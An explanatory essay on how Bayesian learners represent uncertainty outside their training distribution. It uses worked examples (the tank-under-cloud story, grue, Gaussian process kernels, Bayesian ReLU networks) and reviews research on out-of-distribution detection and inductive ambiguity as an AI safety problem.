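# Bayesian Uncertainty Outside the Training Distribution

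## What does a posterior say where the training data are silent?

In Bayesian inference, a learner assigns probabilities to several candidate explanations of its data and updates them as evidence comes in. In machine learning, the data are usually examples with answers attached, such as labeled photographs, and the method produces an answer for each new example and a degree of confidence in it. That confidence matters most for examples unlike the training data, because the learner's past accuracy is a poor guide there.

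*Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, describes a classifier that learns to recognise cats from a training set of only house cats and dogs, then receives a photograph of a wild cat. People know from experience that wild cats are cats, but the training set may not contain that information. A rule that answers "cat" for every feline and a rule that answers "cat" only for house cats would both label every training picture correctly, but they give different answers for the wild cat. A classifier could therefore beat any human on pictures from the original collection and still generalise differently from humans when shown a wild cat. This is an example of inductive ambiguity, in which hypotheses that fit the training data equally well give different answers for a new input.

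A hypothesis, in this setting, is a candidate rule or model that assigns a probability to each possible answer for each input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out how a Bayesian learner handles a collection of them. It starts with a prior, P(H), which is its probability for each hypothesis H before it takes the training data D into account. The likelihood, P(D | H), is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the observed data. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the learner's probability for each hypothesis afterwards:

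P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / P(D)

The denominator is the same for every hypothesis and only makes the probabilities add up to one. To answer a new question, the learner weights each hypothesis's prediction by that hypothesis's posterior probability and adds up the results, which gives the Bayesian model average. Many practical systems skip the averaging and keep only the most probable hypothesis, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. For a neural network, this is one setting of its weights.

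The wild cat is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one that is unlikely under the distribution that produced the training data or outside its support (the set of inputs the distribution can produce). The learner's uncertainty about such an input can have two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself and remains even when the right hypothesis is known, as with the toss of a fair coin. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which hypothesis is right, and suitable further evidence could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone who knows no Swahili may be exactly as unsure whether it means "head" or "tail" as they are about a coin toss, but a dictionary would settle the word's meaning.

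### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Most of what follows rests on one short piece of algebra. Write Bayes' rule for two hypotheses and divide one line by the other. The common denominator cancels, which leaves

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. If the data are equally likely under both hypotheses, that ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

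For independent examples, the likelihood is a product with one factor per example, so each new example multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give to its label. The rules "all felines" and "household felines" give the same probability to the label of any house cat or dog, so the ratio is always 1. However many household pets the training set contains, the odds between the two rules stay at the value set by the designer's prior.

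The training data lower the probability of every hypothesis that mislabels pets. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on fewer hypotheses, which is called posterior contraction. But the contraction stops at the group of hypotheses that agree with one another on every input the training distribution can produce. Inside that group, the posterior is the prior rescaled to add up to one. This is easiest to see when labels contain no noise and each hypothesis gives definite answers. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe an older method for this case, version space learning, in which the learner discards any hypothesis that makes a mistake and keeps the rest without ranking them. A Bayesian learner keeps the same hypotheses but weights them by their prior probabilities.

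Bengio points out in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that even infinite observational data can be compatible with several causal models. Records of barometer readings and storms, for instance, fit a model in which the weather moves the needle, but with suitable parameters they also fit one in which the needle causes the weather. The models' predictions differ only when someone turns the needle by hand, and the records contain no such case. Bengio adds that maximum likelihood training, which looks for a hypothesis that makes the data as probable as possible, will tend to pick one compatible model and ignore the others, because the training objective doesn't require it to keep them.

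### The tank under a cloud

The stock illustration of inductive ambiguity is a story about the US Army that is probably untrue but still useful as an exercise in probability. In the story, researchers trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden in woodland. It did well on their own photographs but failed on new ones, because all the tank pictures had been taken in sunshine and all the pictures of empty woods under cloud. The network had learned to recognise the weather. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, some of which swap the sun and cloud or make the tanks Soviet. Years of searching produced no primary source, and the essay's best guess at an origin is a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at an AI conference in the 1960s.

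Suppose a learner is trained on 100 labelled photographs, 50 of a tank in sunshine and 50 of empty woods under cloud, and considers two hypotheses. The "tank" rule labels a photograph "yes" if it shows a tank, and the "sunny" rule does so if the sun is out. Both rules give probability 1 to all 100 labels, so both have likelihood 1, and if their priors were equal, their posteriors are equal too. For a new photograph of a tank under cloud, the tank rule gives "yes" a probability of 1 and the sunny rule gives it 0, so the model average is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0, or 50%. A learner that kept only one of the rules would be completely certain of its answer, but it could not tell from the training photographs whether it had kept the right one.

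A common alternative to equal priors favours simple hypotheses, after Occam's razor. Bengio's version makes the prior proportional to 2^−L, where L is the length in bits of the shortest description of the hypothesis in some chosen language, so each extra bit halves the prior. Brightness is easier to describe than a tank, so suppose "sunny" takes 10 bits and "tank" takes 13. (Real rules would need far more, but only the difference matters.) The prior odds are then 2^−10 to 2^−13, or 8 to 1 in favour of "sunny", and the photographs don't change them. The model average therefore gives "yes" a probability of 1/9, about 11%, for the tank under cloud.

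So the learner is now 89% confident that there is no tank. That confidence comes entirely from a three-bit difference in description length, not from the photographs. With a difference of 20 bits, the odds would be about a million to one on the same evidence. A simplicity prior is often a good assumption about the world, and a learner could not generalise without some preference of this kind. But here it makes the learner confident in the wrong rule, and the reported probability looks no different from one based on data.

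### How much of the uncertainty is about the hypothesis?

A predicted probability of 50% can come from a coin or from a dispute between two rules, and the model average on its own does not show which. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, separate the two with entropy, the standard measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. The entropy of a set of probabilities p is −Σ p log₂ p, in bits: 1 for a fair coin, 0 for a certainty. Their decomposition is

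entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the separate predictions + mutual information

The term on the left is the total uncertainty about the answer. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, which is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which hypothesis was right, averaged over the posterior. The remaining term is the epistemic part, which is the mutual information between the answer and the hypothesis. It is zero when all the hypotheses give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge.

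For the tank under cloud with equal priors, the averaged prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each rule gives a probability of 0 or 1, so the average entropy of the separate predictions is 0, and the full bit is mutual information. With odds of 8 to 1, the averaged prediction is 1/9. Its entropy is (1/9) × log₂ 9 + (8/9) × log₂ (9/8), or about 0.50 bits, which is also all mutual information.

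Both terms matter if the labels are unreliable. Suppose the person labelling the photographs makes a mistake one time in ten, and each rule allows for this by giving probability 0.9 to the answer it favours and 0.1 to the other. The two likelihoods are still equal, whatever the mistakes. Each rule's prediction now has an entropy of 0.47 bits, with these results:

| New photograph | Prior odds, "sunny" to "tank" | Label errors | Probability of "yes" | Total entropy (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
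|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in sunshine | any | none | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tank under cloud | 1 to 1 | none | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tank under cloud | 8 to 1 | none | 11% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Tank under cloud | 1 to 1 | 1 in 10 | 50% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Tank under cloud | 8 to 1 | 1 in 10 | 19% | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

Depeweg and colleagues show that mutual information also equals the expected drop in the entropy of the learner's posterior when the true label is revealed. In the noise-free example with equal priors, the learner starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which rule is right. A label for a single cloudy tank removes all of that uncertainty, while ten thousand more sunny tanks would remove none. This is why people who build learners that request labels are interested in mutual information.

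Depeweg and colleagues tested the decomposition on a toy problem with a known truth. They drew 750 points from a noisy curve, with many points at the edges and in the centre and few in between, and varied the amount of noise along the curve. The epistemic term rose where the points were scarce. Total uncertainty did not identify those regions because it also responded to the noise. In a second problem, a simulated agent moves about a square and falls back to the start when it crosses one edge. The epistemic term was highest near that edge, although the data were scarcest in a corner away from it. The dynamics near the edge are harder to learn and leave more room for disagreement.

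That second result shows that epistemic uncertainty is not a reliable novelty detector. A tank on a sunny beach would be new to a learner trained only on woodland scenes, but the "tank" and "sunny" rules both predict yes, so the mutual information is zero. It would be positive only if the learner also considered a third rule that depended on trees. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a geometric example of the same problem. If the hypotheses are all rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, those consistent with the data may agree about a new point. If tilted rectangles are also allowed, the same data no longer determine that point's label.

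Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, call the decomposition principled and popular, but note objections that it violates certain axioms one might want such a measure to satisfy. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the set-up. Suppose the classifier received only the average brightness of each photograph, and tanks turned up in all weathers. The presence of a tank in a dim picture would look like pure chance, and more brightness readings would not help. If the classifier received the whole picture, much of that apparent randomness would become uncertainty about which rule to use. More fundamentally, researchers disagree about whether any single probability can express ignorance, so some prefer credal sets, which are sets of distributions.

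### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had given the problem its most general form by the 1950s. An object is "grue" if it is examined before some future date t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" give the same probability to every observation so far, but they predict different colors for the first emerald dug up after t. That emerald corresponds to the tank under cloud. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains, learning by induction requires a distinction between predicates that project to new cases and predicates that do not.

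Whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on the language. In English it seems so, because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But suppose a speaker has learned "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, where "bleen" means blue if examined before t and green otherwise. This speaker needs a date to define "green", which means grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. Description lengths also depend on the language. Between two general-purpose programming languages, they can differ by as much as the length of a program that translates one into the other, and in the tank example three bits were enough to decide the matter. Goodman held that "green" is fit for new predictions because it is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more of their past predictions than "grue".

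Bayes' rule settles part of the riddle. It shows that the emeralds seen so far favour neither hypothesis, so any preference between them must have come from somewhere else. It also determines how uncertain a learner with a given prior should be about the next emerald, and which observation would decide the question. The rest depends on the prior. Bayesians generally say that grue-like hypotheses deserve low prior probabilities. Critics answer that this only restates the old prejudice for green as a prior, and they are right as a point of logic, since no amount of pre-t evidence could have produced the preference. Neural networks present a further difficulty because nobody writes the prior down rule by rule. Instead, the architecture and a prior over the weights jointly imply it.

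To study the effect of a mistaken prior, the MIRI talk supposes that the learner has a prior Q while some unknown prior P is the true one. It assumes that Q contains a grain of truth, meaning that Q gives every rule at least 1/k of the probability that P gives it. In the tank example, suppose the "tank" rule is correct and the learner has odds of 8 to 1 against it. The learner then gives the rule probability 1/9, so k is 9. If it learns the true label after each prediction, its total surprise, measured as −log₂ of the probability it gave to each correct answer, is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. All of that surprise comes at the first cloudy tank. This bound would be an excellent guarantee for a spam filter, but it is less reassuring where one error can be disastrous, because it limits the total surprise and not the harm that the first error does. The talk reported early results suggesting that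 a learner could do well under this assumption and avoid catastrophic behaviour in at least some settings, but it left the work unfinished.

### Ambiguity as a safety problem

The possibility of a single very harmful error brought the subject into AI safety. In 2016 Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, listed eight research problems for systems much more capable than those of the day, and put "inductive ambiguity identification" first. They took the name from a 2014 agenda by their MIRI colleagues Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. The task is to train a system to detect when its training data leave the answer to a new case badly underdetermined, and to consult a human in those cases only. They reasoned that human values are too complex to write down, so a system would have to learn them from examples of outcomes people like and dislike,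 and those examples would never cover every future outcome. They saw the underlying technical challenge as the one that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, called robustness to distributional change.

Their example was the tank story, in which the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and the American tanks under cloud. They also reported a less doubtful case from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had prepared microscope slides of different kinds of bugs on different days. The classifier reached remarkably high accuracy by using the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied by day.

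Taylor and colleagues saw promise in Bayesian classifiers. A classifier with a variable for how much light levels matter to the label could automatically become less certain about pictures whose classification depended on that variable. They wrote that it is difficult to have the right variables and to keep track of the probabilities efficiently. A learner whose hypotheses left out "sunny" would put all its probability on "tank" and be right by luck, while one whose only hypothesis was "sunny" would be certain and wrong about a tank photographed on a cloudy day. They left open under what conditions a Bayesian classifier will identify the ambiguities that matter.

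## Does a posterior grow uncertain on unfamiliar inputs?

A Bayesian learner can have no epistemic uncertainty about inputs far from its training data, although researchers often assume that it becomes less certain there. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, describe a case with only two hypotheses, g and h, that disagree on every possible input. The data follow g but come from only one bounded region. Any input in that region can distinguish g from h, so the learner soon identifies g as correct and has no epistemic uncertainty left about any input, inside the region or outside it.

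A variant of the tank story shows how fast this happens. Suppose the learner considers only two rules, "yes if there is a tank" and "yes if there is no tank", and each allows for one label error in ten. Every label that fits the first rule multiplies the odds in its favour by 9 (0.9/0.1), so five such labels take even odds to 59,049 to 1. Even if all five photographs show sunlit woodland, the learner will be just as sure which rule applies to a tank under cloud or in a snowstorm. It has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but its prior contained no rule that works in sunshine and fails elsewhere.

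Uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs only if the hypotheses that remain probable after training agree about familiar inputs and disagree about unfamiliar ones. Training only moves probability among hypotheses already in the prior, so the prior must have given such hypotheses some weight. This is hard to check for a neural network because nobody has written down its prior over input-output functions (the function-space prior).

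### The variance of a Gaussian process

Gaussian processes let the designer state the function-space prior directly. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The designer specifies the mean function, usually zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which is the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. When the kernel is large, the value at one input carries a lot of information about the value at the other.

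Suppose each observation is the function's value plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². After training on a set of inputs X, the posterior variance of the function at a new input x is

variance(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x)

The first term is the prior variance at x, and the second is how much the data reduce it. K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, I is the identity matrix, and k(x, X) lists the kernel values between the new input and each training input. The observed answers do not appear in the formula, so for a fixed kernel, the uncertainty depends only on where the data lie, and even very surprising answers would not raise it.

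With a single training input x₁, the formula becomes ordinary arithmetic:

variance(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + σ²)

This example uses a noise variance of 0.01, a training point at 0, and the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two inputs and the length scale ℓ is 1. At the training point, the posterior variance is 1 − 1/1.01, or about 0.01. At distance 1, the kernel is 0.607 and its square is 0.368, so the variance is 1 − 0.368/1.01, or about 0.64. At distance 3, the squared kernel is only 0.0001, and the variance rounds to its prior value of 1.00.

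The linear kernel, k(x, x′) = xx′, gives a prior over straight lines through the origin with an unknown slope. With one training point at x = 1, the posterior variance is x² − x²/1.01, or about 0.01x². At x = 3 it is about 0.09, compared with a prior variance of 9. The single observation removes 99% of the prior variance at every input except the origin, where the prior variance was already zero. This happens because the height of a line through the origin at any other point determines its height everywhere, just as data from one region settled everything in the case of g and h.

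A third kernel, for functions that repeat exactly every 3 units, gives a different pattern from both of these. The table shows the posterior variance at increasing distances from the training point. For the linear kernel, the training point is at x = 1 and distances are measured away from the origin.

| Kernel | Functions under the prior | Distance 0 | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
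| RBF, exp(−d²/2) | smooth, unrelated over long distances | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Linear, xx′ | straight lines through the origin | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Periodic, exp(−2 sin²(πd/3)) | repeating every 3 units | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

All three learners follow the same rule of inference, but at distance 3 the data leave one learner's uncertainty unchanged, while another is as certain as it is at the training point. More data at the training point would widen this difference. A thousand observations there would lower the RBF variance at distance 1 only from 0.636 to 0.632, but would lower the linear variance at x = 3 from 0.09 to 0.00009.

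D'Angelo and Henning explain why the RBF kernel behaves well in simple problems. Its prior variance is the same everywhere, and conditioning on the data subtracts a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each training input. Statisticians use a similar sum to estimate the density of inputs. The posterior variance is therefore roughly a constant minus the density of the training data, which is what an OOD detector needs. This property comes from the kernel and does not follow from Bayes' rule.

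### Neural networks as kernels

A Bayesian neural network has a posterior distribution over its weights instead of a single fitted value for each one. Nobody can compute that posterior exactly for a network of ordinary size, so when a network is confident about an unfamiliar input, the cause may be the approximation rather than the prior. To separate these two causes, D'Angelo and Henning started with infinitely wide networks, for which exact inference is possible.

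A network with one hidden layer computes its output by adding up the contributions of its hidden units. Under the prior, each unit has independent random weights. If the variance of the output weights shrinks in proportion to the number of units, the sum neither explodes nor vanishes as the layer grows, and by the central limit theorem it approaches a Gaussian. The same holds jointly for the outputs at any finite set of inputs, so the network becomes a Gaussian process. Radford Neal proved this in the 1990s, and later researchers extended it to deeper networks. The kernel is

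k(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² × E[φ(z(x)) φ(z(x′))]

where σ_b² and σ_w² are the prior variances of the biases and the (rescaled) weights, z(x) is the signal that reaches a hidden unit, φ is the activation function that the unit applies to it, and E is the average over the prior. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, cite a further proof that the exact posterior of a wide network also converges to that of the matching Gaussian process. The variance formula therefore carries over, and the choice of activation function affects what the network is uncertain about.

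The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network depends on the angle between two inputs and on how far each lies from the origin, not just on the distance between them. If the network has no biases, the kernel for two inputs on the same ray from the origin is a multiple of the linear kernel, because the angle between them is zero. So the linear row of the table also describes, up to scale, how such a network treats one training point and new inputs farther out in the same direction.

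D'Angelo and Henning compared several kernels on 20 training points drawn from two clusters in a plane. With the RBF kernel, uncertainty was low at the clusters and high elsewhere. An infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network predicted well near the data, but its uncertainty did not follow the outline of the clusters. A network with a cosine activation function, whose kernel is close to the RBF kernel, gave almost the same result as the RBF kernel. So did a network of RBF units, although its uncertainty faded toward the edges of the plane. In a harder test with 50 training points in two concentric rings, only the RBF kernel and the RBF network gave high uncertainty both in the empty centre and in the gap between the rings.

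They then checked networks of ordinary size, mostly with layers of 5 to 100 units, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that follows the true posterior more closely than faster approximations do. At moderate widths the uncertainty already resembled that of the infinite network with the same activation function. The ReLU pattern also appeared when they recast the problem as classification. They also kept the network fixed and changed only the variance of the prior over its weights. Both versions fitted the data, but their uncertainty outside the data differed greatly. These were small problems, and sampling is never exact, but the match between exact and sampled results is good evidence that better inference alone would not make a ReLU network uncertain on the right inputs.

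On images, the RBF kernel no longer had a clear advantage. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes to tell two handwritten digits apart, using 1,000 images for each pair, and tested whether uncertainty separated those digits from other images. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input receives a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the OOD inputs were the other eight digits, an RBF kernel with length scale 5 scored 0.892 and a one-layer ReLU network scored 0.884. When they were pictures of clothing, the ReLU network scored higher, 0.995 to 0.979. The RBF kernel compares images pixel by pixel, and by that measure some OOD images were closer to the training images than some test images of the two digits were, so a prior that ties uncertainty to distance is useful only if the distance reflects relevant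 similarities.

A designer could instead choose the function-space prior first and then look for a network that has it. Sendera and colleagues train both the activation function and the variances of the weight priors until functions drawn from the network resemble functions drawn from a chosen Gaussian process. Their network with a single wide hidden layer matched or beat an earlier method that used deep networks and more complicated priors. But the training compares the two sets of functions only at inputs the designer selects. D'Angelo and Henning had raised this difficulty about older methods of this kind, one of which reproduced the intended functions inside the chosen range but drifted from them outside it. A designer who wants the network to be uncertain on unforeseen inputs would need to cover those inputs when setting the prior, which is close to training on OOD data.

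### The cost of doubt

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that high uncertainty outside the data can conflict with good generalisation. Their example uses 35 noisy points from a sine wave. A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel fits the wave where it has data and becomes uncertain beyond. One with a periodic kernel continues the wave beyond the data, with little uncertainty anywhere. On held-out points from the same range as the data, the periodic kernel's mean squared error was about half the RBF kernel's (0.014 against 0.029). Its prior was concentrated on periodic functions, while the RBF kernel's prior covered a much wider variety. That variety also makes the RBF kernel's predictions uncertain outside the range.

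The training data were more probable under the periodic kernel, which is less uncertain about distant inputs, than under the RBF kernel. Their log probability averaged about −23.5 under the periodic kernel and −27.6 under the RBF kernel, a difference that corresponds to odds of roughly 58 to 1. A learner that initially gave the two kernels equal weight would therefore end up relying almost entirely on the periodic one, and would lose most of its uncertainty about distant inputs after seeing only nearby data.

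The learner's confidence outside the range is justified if the wave continues there, and a system that flagged every distant input would then raise false alarms. If the wave stops just past the last observation, the learner is confident and wrong. The 35 points fit both possibilities equally well, just as the emeralds seen so far fit both green and grue. This toy problem shows that a prior can be excellent for prediction and useless for detecting OOD inputs, even when the inference contains no errors, but one example cannot show how often this conflict arises in practice.

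### Overconfidence far from the data

A year earlier, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. They began with a known defect: an ordinary ReLU network becomes arbitrarily confident about almost any input that is scaled up far enough, as Hein and other colleagues had proved in 2019. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger factors, it eventually enters an outermost region and stays there. From then on, the network's output grows in proportion to the factor, and the logistic function that turns outputs into probabilities gives an answer ever closer to 0 or 1.

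Kristiadi and colleagues replaced the single weight setting with a Gaussian distribution over weights. For a yes/no question, if the output has mean m and variance v, the averaged probability of "yes" is approximately

logistic( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

Far from the data, m and √v both grow in proportion to the scaling factor, so their ratio levels off and the confidence stops short of certainty. They also proved that a Gaussian over the last layer's weights alone is enough for this, so adding the treatment to an already trained network takes little computation.

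The limit on confidence depends on the spread of the weights. Suppose the output is wx, and w has mean 2 and standard deviation 1. As x grows, the ratio approaches 2/√(π/8), or 3.19, and the confidence approaches 96%. With a standard deviation of 4 the limit is 69%, and with 0.1 it is almost exactly 100%. More data normally narrow the posterior over w, so this protection against overconfidence weakens as the training set grows.

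The proof is limited to ReLU networks that answer yes/no questions, a Gaussian distribution over the weights, the approximate formula above, and inputs scaled toward infinity. Any Gaussian with enough spread would do, even if it is not a posterior, so the theorem is about averaging over varied weights rather than learning from evidence. In the experiments, Kristiadi and colleagues used Laplace approximations, which centre a Gaussian on the MAP estimate and set its width from the curvature of the log posterior there. They tuned the prior variance to give high confidence on held-out familiar images and low confidence on images of random noise, so they had already used one kind of OOD input before testing the method on enlarged noise.

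On four yes/no image tasks, ordinary networks had an average confidence of 99% to 100% when given noise images with every pixel value multiplied by 100. The last-layer Bayesian treatment lowered this to between 51% and 68%. It also lowered confidence on familiar images, for example from 96% to 76% in a task based on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

Results with ten classes were less uniform. For a network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the treatment cut the average confidence on noise multiplied by 2,000 from 98.7% to 17.4%. For a network trained on handwritten digits, confidence fell only from 100% to 99.9%, though a Laplace approximation over all the layers brought it down to 56%. The gains on realistic OOD images were small, with the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers rising from 0.958 to 0.964.

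Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) qualified the first paper's claim eight months later in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. They wrote that a finite Bayesian ReLU network can still be overconfident far from the data because its variance grows only with the square of the distance. To fix this, they add a Gaussian process that corresponds to infinitely many ReLU units spread along each input dimension. In one dimension, with the scale set to 1, the added variance is x³/3. It is negligible near the origin, where they place the data, but eventually outgrows every other term. In the example with a standard deviation of 1, it lowers the confidence at x = 100 from 96% to 63% and the limit to 50%. With more than two classes, the predicted probabilities approach an even split.

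The training data barely affect the added process, and its uncertainty far from the data is the prior uncertainty that Kristiadi and colleagues gave it. They got the uncertainty they wanted by adding hypotheses that make the same predictions near the data and different ones elsewhere. Even this stronger guarantee would not help much with the tank under cloud. Clouds darken a photograph, and if black is represented as zero, darkening moves the photograph toward the origin and away from the region the theorem covers.

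### Confident labels for new inputs

A different objection is that uncertainty about the label is the wrong quantity for detecting OOD inputs, however well the learner computes it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, ICML 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only to tell cars from trucks. If a dog shares some of the features that separate trucks from cars, the classifier may confidently label it a truck, because the training task gave it no reason to learn how dogs differ from either. Conversely, the label of a photograph from the training distribution may be uncertain because the photograph contains several objects.

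Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers of various designs and sizes, treating ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as familiar. The OOD images came from three other collections: ImageNet pictures from classes outside the original 1,000, close-ups of textures, and photographs of plants and animals. For each classifier, they set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images and counted how many OOD images also passed. With the probability of the most likely label as the score, an average of 66.5% of the OOD images passed. With each of three other scores based on the network's outputs, the average was also over 60%.

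Larger models did better but did not solve the problem. On the further ImageNet pictures, the share that passed fell from 83% for a small network to 56% for the largest, which was pretrained on a vast collection of internet images. Images of stripes were especially difficult, because the classifiers were about as confident on them as on familiar photographs. The opposite kind of failure also occurred, as the scores barely separated familiar images with several possible labels from OOD images, with an AUROC of around 0.6.

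These figures come from ordinary networks with one weight setting, and the scores mix aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty, so they do not by themselves count against a posterior. Li and colleagues argue separately that as the training set grows, the posterior over the weights collapses and the epistemic uncertainty disappears. If epistemic uncertainty were the right measure of novelty, no input would count as OOD once there was enough familiar data.

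They illustrated this with a network pretrained on ImageNet-1K, whose features they used to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. They applied a last-layer Laplace approximation, as Kristiadi and colleagues had done. As they increased the amount of training data, the posterior contracted and the detection of OOD images got worse, until it approached the performance of a single MAP estimate.

The result fits the variance formula, but the general argument is too broad. A linear layer on fixed features resembles the linear kernel, where data from one place reduce uncertainty everywhere. With a more varied set of hypotheses, uncertainty need not shrink everywhere. Observing any number of sunny tanks doesn't change the prior odds between the "tank" and "sunny" rules. D'Angelo and Henning likewise note that disagreement outside the training distribution may persist even with infinite data, though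 they doubt that "epistemic" is a good word for uncertainty that no data from the task itself could reduce. Li and colleagues' experiment is therefore evidence about a common approximation that takes little compute, not about every possible posterior.

Fixing the features before applying Bayesian inference can also exclude the hypotheses that would distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. If a dog and a cat have the same features, every setting of the last layer gives them the same output, so a posterior over that layer can't be more uncertain about the dog than about the cat.

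### Novelty and ambiguity

A defender of Bayesian uncertainty can reply that a safe system needs to recognize when the evidence leaves the right answer undetermined, not when an input is new, since almost every input is new in some respect. Research on inductive ambiguity had the same aim. The photographs of the tank on a sunny beach and the tank under cloud are both new, but the "tank" and "sunny" rules give different answers only for the cloudy one, so the system needs to ask for help only with that photograph.

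Some of Li and colleagues' results support this reply. They tested outlier exposure, a method that trains a network to be uncertain about a large set of OOD images. It improved detection of most kinds of unfamiliar object. But it cut accuracy by more than 10% on shifted versions of the familiar classes, such as blurred or noisy pictures, where the right answer had not changed. Li and colleagues advise that many applications need a model that copes with mild changes rather than merely flags them.

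The reply also changes how one reads their detection scores. In a test with text, they used a language model trained on several genres of writing, including fiction and transcribed conversation, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the 95% threshold, it accepted as familiar at least 95% of sentence pairs from a collection based on image captions. That is a terrible score for a novelty detector, but those pairs pose the same three-way question, so confidence would be a mistake only where the model's answers were wrong. The detection score does not measure whether they were.

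This also makes the shrinking posterior look less damaging. With few examples, the posterior left the boundaries between airplanes, dogs and trucks uncertain, which happened to make some predictions on OOD images uncertain too. More examples settled the boundaries and removed that useful side effect, but within the model's small set of hypotheses, they justified greater confidence about which of the three labels fitted best.

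However, the reply assumes that one of the available answers is right. If a classifier of cars and trucks is shown a dog, neither answer is right, but all the remaining hypotheses may agree on "truck", so the evidence appears to settle the question. Adding a "something else" class helps only as far as the designer can anticipate what will belong in it. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans into that class, but failed with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

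The reply also assumes that the prior includes the right rival hypotheses. Agreement between "tank" and "sunny" about the beach is reassuring only if no plausible third rule depends on trees. The designer may not have thought of such a rule, or the network's features may be unable to express it. The posterior would then show no ambiguity, and the beach's novelty may be the only warning. Novelty is therefore a separate reason to suspect that the list of hypotheses is incomplete.

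Neither set of experiments tests how well a posterior detects real ambiguity. D'Angelo and Henning judged uncertainty mainly by whether it followed the density of the data, and Li and colleagues by whether it showed which collection an image came from. A direct test would need training data that fit at least two known rules, and new inputs, some where the rules agree and some where they conflict. A posterior that detects ambiguity well would be confident about the beach and uncertain about the cloud, even if both photographs were equally unlike the training set.

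## Does averaging over hypotheses improve predictions in new environments?

A posterior can show that an input is ambiguous, but a learner usually still has to make a prediction. The standard Bayesian method is model averaging, which weights each hypothesis's prediction by its posterior probability. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue that averaging should help most with neural networks. They treat ordinary training as a crude approximation of the average that gives all the posterior probability to a single weight setting. This does little harm when the data leave only one plausible setting, but a modern network can fit its training data with many settings that disagree about new inputs.

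Averaging over hypotheses can change the prediction as well as its confidence. Suppose three rules fit the training data, with posterior probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. For a new photograph, the most probable rule answers "no" and the other two answer "yes". A learner that keeps only the most probable rule answers "no", while the model average gives "yes" a probability of 60%. If the posterior probabilities are sound, "yes" is more likely to be correct.

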